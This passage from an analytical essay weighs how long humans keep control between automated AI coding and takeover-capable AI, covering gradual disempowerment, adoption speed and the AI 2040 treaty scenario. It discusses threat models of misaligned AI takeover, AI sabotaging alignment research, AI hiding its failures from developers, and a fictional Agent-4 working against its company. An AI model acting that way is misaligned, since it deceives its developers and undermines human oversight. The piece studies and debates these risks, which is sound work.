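The second point supports Davidson's view more than Duvenaud's, because it describes a few people gaining power over the rest. Whether those few also lose power depends on how many there are. Davidson's attempt at the strongest opposing case has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of firms that adapt the models. Customers come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. People who object use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this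 case more convincing than expected. Agreement among so many parties would be much harder than among two governments and a few companies.

Voting is another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents called the A-corp, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment partly by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Duvenaud expects people to keep voting but gain little from it, because politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, then find that competition with other countries leaves them no workable way to do so.

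Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this kind of account leaves out half of what happens when a society meets a new technology. Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss reinforces the next, but they include no feedback in the other direction, such as people organising to stop the losses. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems exist, because people respond to what they think is coming. Recent polls already show substantial public concern about AI and data centres, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

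This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but opposition wouldn't necessarily lengthen the interval. A successful movement could slow or reverse adoption, though a government that felt threatened might automate its police and army sooner.

Davidson also argues that people could study a gradual problem as it developed and fix it with AI's help, whereas by the time a sudden takeover is visible, it may be too late. A commenter on Critch's post similarly argued that most power is held by people who strongly oppose human extinction, so the main task is to agree that extinction is coming, and AI could help with that for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) counters that human control would decrease subtly, and people might not notice until they had already given up their authority.

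Davidson's last objection applies to AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. If the process takes years, millions of superintelligent AIs will spend those years working on alignment at over a hundred times human speed. Either they are aligned well enough to make progress, and AI becomes steadily more trustworthy, or they are misaligned enough to sabotage the work, and the danger becomes an ordinary takeover. A slow decline requires AI to stay between these two conditions for a long time, which Davidson considers possible but less likely. If Davidson is right, very long intervals are improbable for slightly misaligned AI, but the argument has little bearing on AI that faithfully serves competing companies and states.

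### Is adoption a matter of decades?

The best-known case for a slow pace is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, which is slower, and from reorganising companies, professions and laws around the products, which is slower still. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In slides for a talk on the paper, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

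On this view, human control can keep up with AI. People will spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI, and institutions will have time to learn from accidents. Narayanan thinks there is work to do on catastrophic risks but "we're on track". He recommends making society more resilient and helping AI to spread, rather than trying to slow it down.

An obvious objection is that people took up chatbots far faster than factories took up electric motors. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having instant access to a tool is different from integrating it into an organisation's work. This distinction holds for most organisations, but it doesn't show how long integration will take. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their paper, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier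 technologies.

The pace of adoption makes a large difference to the interval. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. Going from 10% to 90% takes this ratio from 1:9 to 9:1, an 81-fold increase, or a little over six doublings:

| Time for the ratio to double | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| 7 months | under 4 years |
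| 1 year | 6 years |
| 3 years | 19 years |
| 5 years | 32 years |

Software development at AI companies belongs in the top row. Anthropic said Claude had written more than 90% of its codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If AI wrote less than a tenth of the company's code when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the change took at most three and a half years.

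This is close to the fastest case of adoption, because Anthropic makes the tool, programmers can test code at once, and few regulations stand in the way. Adoption is much further behind in physical work, because few humanoid robots do industrial jobs yet. Most other office work probably lies in between, and Scott Alexander's wide range for the diffusion gap allows for both fast and slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of decades remains plausible for hospitals and courts, but it was wrong for the industry that matters most to how fast AI improves.

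Writing code is also different from deciding what to build, so humans can still be in charge when AI writes a large share of the code. But this does make them dependent on AI, as METR's trouble finding developers willing to work without it suggests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. During that stage a person would still approve each decision, which could preserve human control or just make its loss harder to see.

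Slow adoption alone does not refute the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, because the mechanism they describe also works slowly. It does give people time to build institutions that preserve their influence when nobody needs their labour. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use that time well, while Duvenaud expects competition to prevent them from doing so.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

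In November 2026, AI companies argued in public about whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decision-making. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control".

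Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". But he distinguished governing from doing particular tasks. In an Axios follow-up, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he said that letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software from start to finish is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. He also said it may make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to limit job losses and AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

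Davidson would go further than any of the three executives. If AI is truly aligned, Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control, because humans are selfish and often incompetent.

All three executives rejected a general transfer of power, but gradual disempowerment could happen without anyone supporting one, through the kind of delegation Amodei defends. People could hand over one useful task at a time, each for a good reason such as saving lives, which is also why Duvenaud's surgeon loses the job. Amodei's distinction would protect people only if somebody kept checking whether the tasks, taken together, had begun to amount to governing, and could take some of them back. Amodei recognises part of this problem, since he is willing to stop some uses of AI, but a company that stops alone gives its rivals an advantage.

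## AI 2040: a ten-year delay by treaty

A long delay would require rival companies and countries to slow down together. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040* in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen and his five co-authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, call this Plan A and describe it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Because they intend the plan to avoid disempowerment, they don't estimate when humans would lose control, but the scenario does suggest how much time people could add to the interval if they tried.

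### From two months to five years

AI 2040 assumes that the American government makes good decisions, while other governments behave as the authors think they would in reality. AI is the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts, partly because it is losing the AI race. Both countries pause all training of new models, then resume in 2030 under shared rules. By 2035 AI equals or surpasses top human experts in every field, and governments stop it from becoming more capable while researchers, helped by AI, work on alignment. In 2040 governments allow AI to become more capable again, moving towards superintelligence.

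Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out these dates along with those of Plan D, the branch in which the United States keeps racing:

| Milestone | Racing | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | early 2030 | between 2030 and 2035 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | late 2030 | 2035 |
| Superintelligence | early 2031 | 2040 |

The date range for the automated coder under the deal is inferred from the other dates. It implies five to ten years from automated coding to superintelligence, compared with about one year in the race. Under the deal, top-expert-dominating AI arrives about five years before superintelligence, compared with the default of two months quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040*.

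The deal postpones top-expert AI by almost five years, so only about half of the ten-year delay falls between top-expert AI and superintelligence.

The five-year period could be longer. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that people should give trustworthy AI systems until 2100 if the systems need that long to be sure superintelligence is safe.

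Even in this scenario, people deliberately hand so much over to AI around 2040 that they could no longer shut it all down. Alexander explains that AI would have the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments would still set policy. People still decide their collective future if the AI is aligned, but if they have misjudged it, they cannot undo the handover.

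### Counting chips and being able to destroy them

The deal starts with chips because software can cross a border in seconds, but training a leading model takes enormous data centres full of chips that only a few factories can make. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip) declare them first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. They cannot trace about 1% of sales. Satellite images help them find half of those chips, and both governments offer cash and amnesty for the rest. Companies may keep running existing models for customers in data centres fitted with devices that would reveal any new training.

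From 2030, companies must publish almost all their AI research but keep the trained models private. Leaked models would speed up hidden projects and make misuse easier, according to *AI 2040 transparency plan*. Publishing the research lets outsiders spot dangerous methods and companies in many countries catch up. Governments also steer progress towards larger computers instead of better algorithms, because a data centre can be shut down, unlike an algorithm that has leaked.

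In the story, the world's stock of chips grows 300-fold, from about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. If the deal collapsed, these extra chips, which Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder", could make a new race much faster than the one the deal had stopped.

AI 2040 proposes making the chips easy to destroy. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal failed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy them first. The United States would likewise destroy its data centres in Mongolia before China could seize them. Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if hidden projects are a serious threat and both the inspections and the destruction are reliable.

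The deal must also start early. *Additional research for Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, says that hidden projects are much more worrying if the deal begins once AI has automated coding. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before that.

Finally, researchers must be able to contain AI up to top-expert level, even if it is misaligned, and then solve alignment with its help. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a defender of the plan told a sceptic that the pause would last longer if alignment took longer, and that governments would have to stop at a less capable AI if containment failed.

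### The slowdown in AI 2027

AI 2027 already had one ending in which people slow AI development down. It splits from the race ending at the committee's vote in October 2027. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, finds proof that Agent-4 has been working against the company, and shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds replacements whose written reasoning people can follow. The government gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of its American rivals, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50% and protects its lead over China. By April 2028 OpenBrain has an aligned superintelligence, thirteen months after the superhuman coder, compared with nine months for the misaligned one in the race ending.

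Four months are enough only because the researchers solve alignment on nearly their first attempt. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this ending to a "hail mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and says *AI 2040* makes it succeed to show that success was possible in theory.

Kokotajlo now says three months would be nowhere near enough. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he explains that a capable AI could hide its failures until it was too late, so developers would not get the quick feedback that most engineering relies on. They might also have to stop several times and retrain with a different design. He expects the work to take more than a year, and he doubts humans alone could finish it in a decade. He thinks a few years is plausible with the help of a billion aligned, human-level AIs thinking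 a hundred times faster than people.

A much longer slowdown would have been hard to fit into AI 2027, because AI has already automated coding and no inspections are in place when the committee votes. AI 2040 allows a longer one by placing the decision a year before AI automates coding, when governments still have time to count the chips.

Plan C, one of the alternatives in AI 2040, is a short slowdown like the one in AI 2027. AI 2040 calls it a bad plan, but its authors disagree about how bad. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover under Plan C at about 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third, and Ryan Greenblatt at about 20%.

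### What a longer interval buys

Lifland compared the main options by how long each would leave between the automated coder and AI capable of taking over. The figures, which Hamamoto reports, are medians that assume governments or companies attempt each plan from early 2029:

| Response | Interval | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with at least 1% of resources for safety | about 1 year | 25% |
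| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% |
| Sabotage of China's AI projects | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified deal with China | about 6 years | 72% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but they imply that what people do with the time matters as well as how much of it they have. The second row has only about five weeks more than the first, yet its chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher. The estimates of effort also support this. The interval is six times as long under the deal as in the race, but it allows 5,000 times as much safety work, a million researcher-years instead of 200.

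The plans derive from an earlier set by Greenblatt (2025), whose Plan A also involved about ten years of slow, cooperative development. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under that plan and 75% under one with almost no safety effort. Lifland's figures imply a 28% risk under the verified deal, four times Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A, although both agree that delay is valuable.

### Would governments agree to it?

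AI 2040's authors don't expect Plan A to happen. They put its chances at 3% to 15%, or 5% to 20% if something similar counts. All five who gave estimates consider the race the most likely path, at 25% to 50%.

One reader objected that the story needs political leaders to accept by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that they must settle AI policy with China. Most politicians, the reader said, treat AI and China as separate subjects. Some people in Washington do know the argument, including Vice President JD Vance, who read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). *Additional research for Plan A* expects more political will once AI has larger effects on daily life. But the deal works best if it starts before AI automates coding, and the effects that would persuade politicians may come only afterwards.

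The leading AI companies would probably resist too. "AI 2040" predicts that they would argue for some other strategy that would also let them keep accumulating power.

China might not expect to lose to the United States, and so might see no reason to accept one of the most invasive agreements in history. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique, notes that the American lead in AI models is only about eight months, while China leads in power plants, batteries, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but replied that it would strengthen the American case, since whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. That helps only if the country that is ahead also wants to stop. In the scenario, American leaders want to stop because they fear losing control of AI, but *AI 2040* assumes this rather than predicting it.

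Another reader pointed out that what is good for China may not be good for Xi Jinping and the officials who would decide. The reply was that these leaders risk losing power, or even their lives, if they lose a race to superintelligence. That is a strong incentive only for leaders who believe superintelligence is near. Timothy B. Lee, who is sceptical about self-sufficient AI, found the scenario so implausible that he was not sure where to start. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A.

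### Settling disputes and catching cheats

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method because it could let an AI gain new abilities after passing its safety checks, while Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi, and after they threaten and shout at each other, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

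The critique objects that this is a bad way to settle disputes. If arguing fails, the only retaliation the deal leaves each side is to wreck the other's economy along with its own, and governments would want to know the steps in between before signing. Nuclear deterrence also depends on radar that can show whether missiles are in the air, and no instrument shows as clearly that AI research has become dangerous. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* makes a similar point about inspections, since somebody must still decide whether missing chips are an accounting error or evidence of a hidden project.

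Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to impose, that open research plus the threat of destruction would improve on the present, and that he would welcome a better procedure. This is a fair argument that the deal is better than no deal, but it does not settle whether two rivals would sign something so incomplete.

One reader thought the speed limit could slow algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of two. The reader imagined an American regulator with 200 staff, swamped by complaints about bias and the environment, failing to stop a small advance in India before everybody had copied it. If everything slowed by a factor of two, one year from automated coding to takeover-capable AI would become two years, not six. Limits on the use of chips would have to provide the rest of the delay.

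Hidden projects worried the critics less than the authors expected, though one critic asked why a secret Chinese programme would need more than ten years to do what an open race does in one. The authors replied that the programme would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, when the world had 200 million and used about half of them for AI research. That is 1/200 of the research computing, so a year's work would take 200 years if it needed a fixed amount of computation. The authors' estimate of more than ten years therefore already allows for large improvements in algorithms.

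The estimate still limits how long a pause can safely last. The same reader worked out from the story that the secret programme would reach superintelligence around 2044. AI 2040 predicts that better monitoring and reliable lie detectors will rule out such a programme by 2040, which is optimistic for technology that does not exist yet. Much more efficient algorithms would be a greater threat to the pause. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers can train dangerous AI, no deal between countries that distrust each other can hold.

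Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, would rather stop AI development altogether. He called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but he expects people who use AI to help with alignment research to settle on wrong answers. A full shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S, would postpone the start of the interval if it came before human-level AI, whereas Plan A would lengthen the interval.

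AI 2040 says Plan S might be better than its own Plan A, but raises the concern that Plan S would collapse within about a decade and the race would then resume with less safety research done. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A reader suggested destroying the chip factories as well, so that rebuilding them after a collapse would take another 10 to 20 years. The reply was that this might be as good as Plan A or better, though a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be worth much more if few others existed.

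### Who could read everybody's conversations

Inspectors who can check every data centre could also read what people say to AI. The critique describes this as alarming because, in the story, nearly all business and politics runs through AI. By its account, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve customers under a firm promise to keep no records, compared with 100 billion without one. The plan would also stop companies from releasing advanced models that people could run privately on their own machines.

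Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a shutdown, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would know less about it. He added that the plan would still work reasonably well if it allowed private models and exempted far more computing from record-keeping.

Another critic was not reassured, arguing that governments could choose a version of any plan that gives them more power, and that nothing in Plan A stops them from dropping the privacy rules. Kokotajlo answered that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than a single dictator. That is true, but a treaty that kept AI under human control could still leave most people with little say.

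### What governments did in 2026

On 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI will destroy humanity a hoax, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements need careful management but that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation".

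China's economic planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, AsiaOne reported. The draft exempts work that is already public, but controls of this kind are meant to keep AI research from rivals, who would read it under Plan A.

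The European Union's AI Act is the most developed law. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

None of these acts limits how fast a company may use AI to improve AI. AI 2027's race ending assumes that people impose no delay, and for now that assumption fits best. This is consistent with AI 2040, in which American politics changes only with the 2028 election and a transparency law passed in 2027 makes little difference.

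Timing is a bigger problem, because the deal should start before AI automates coding. According to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that AI had about a 50% chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028, and the group has since moved its forecasts earlier. Even on the September figure, a treaty in 2029 would have at least an even chance of coming too late to work as the story describes.

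The team has since proposed a quicker route, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to do the same. Kokotajlo also told the senators that leading laboratories use about half their computing power for AI research and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly. The team has also suggested letting companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If three generations of AI separated automated coding from superintelligence, and each had to wait nine months before helping to build the next, the rule alone would make the interval at least 27 months.

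Trump said in early November that guardrails would be acceptable if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. The AI Futures Project argues that domestic rules could meet this condition, because Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and would therefore slow down too.
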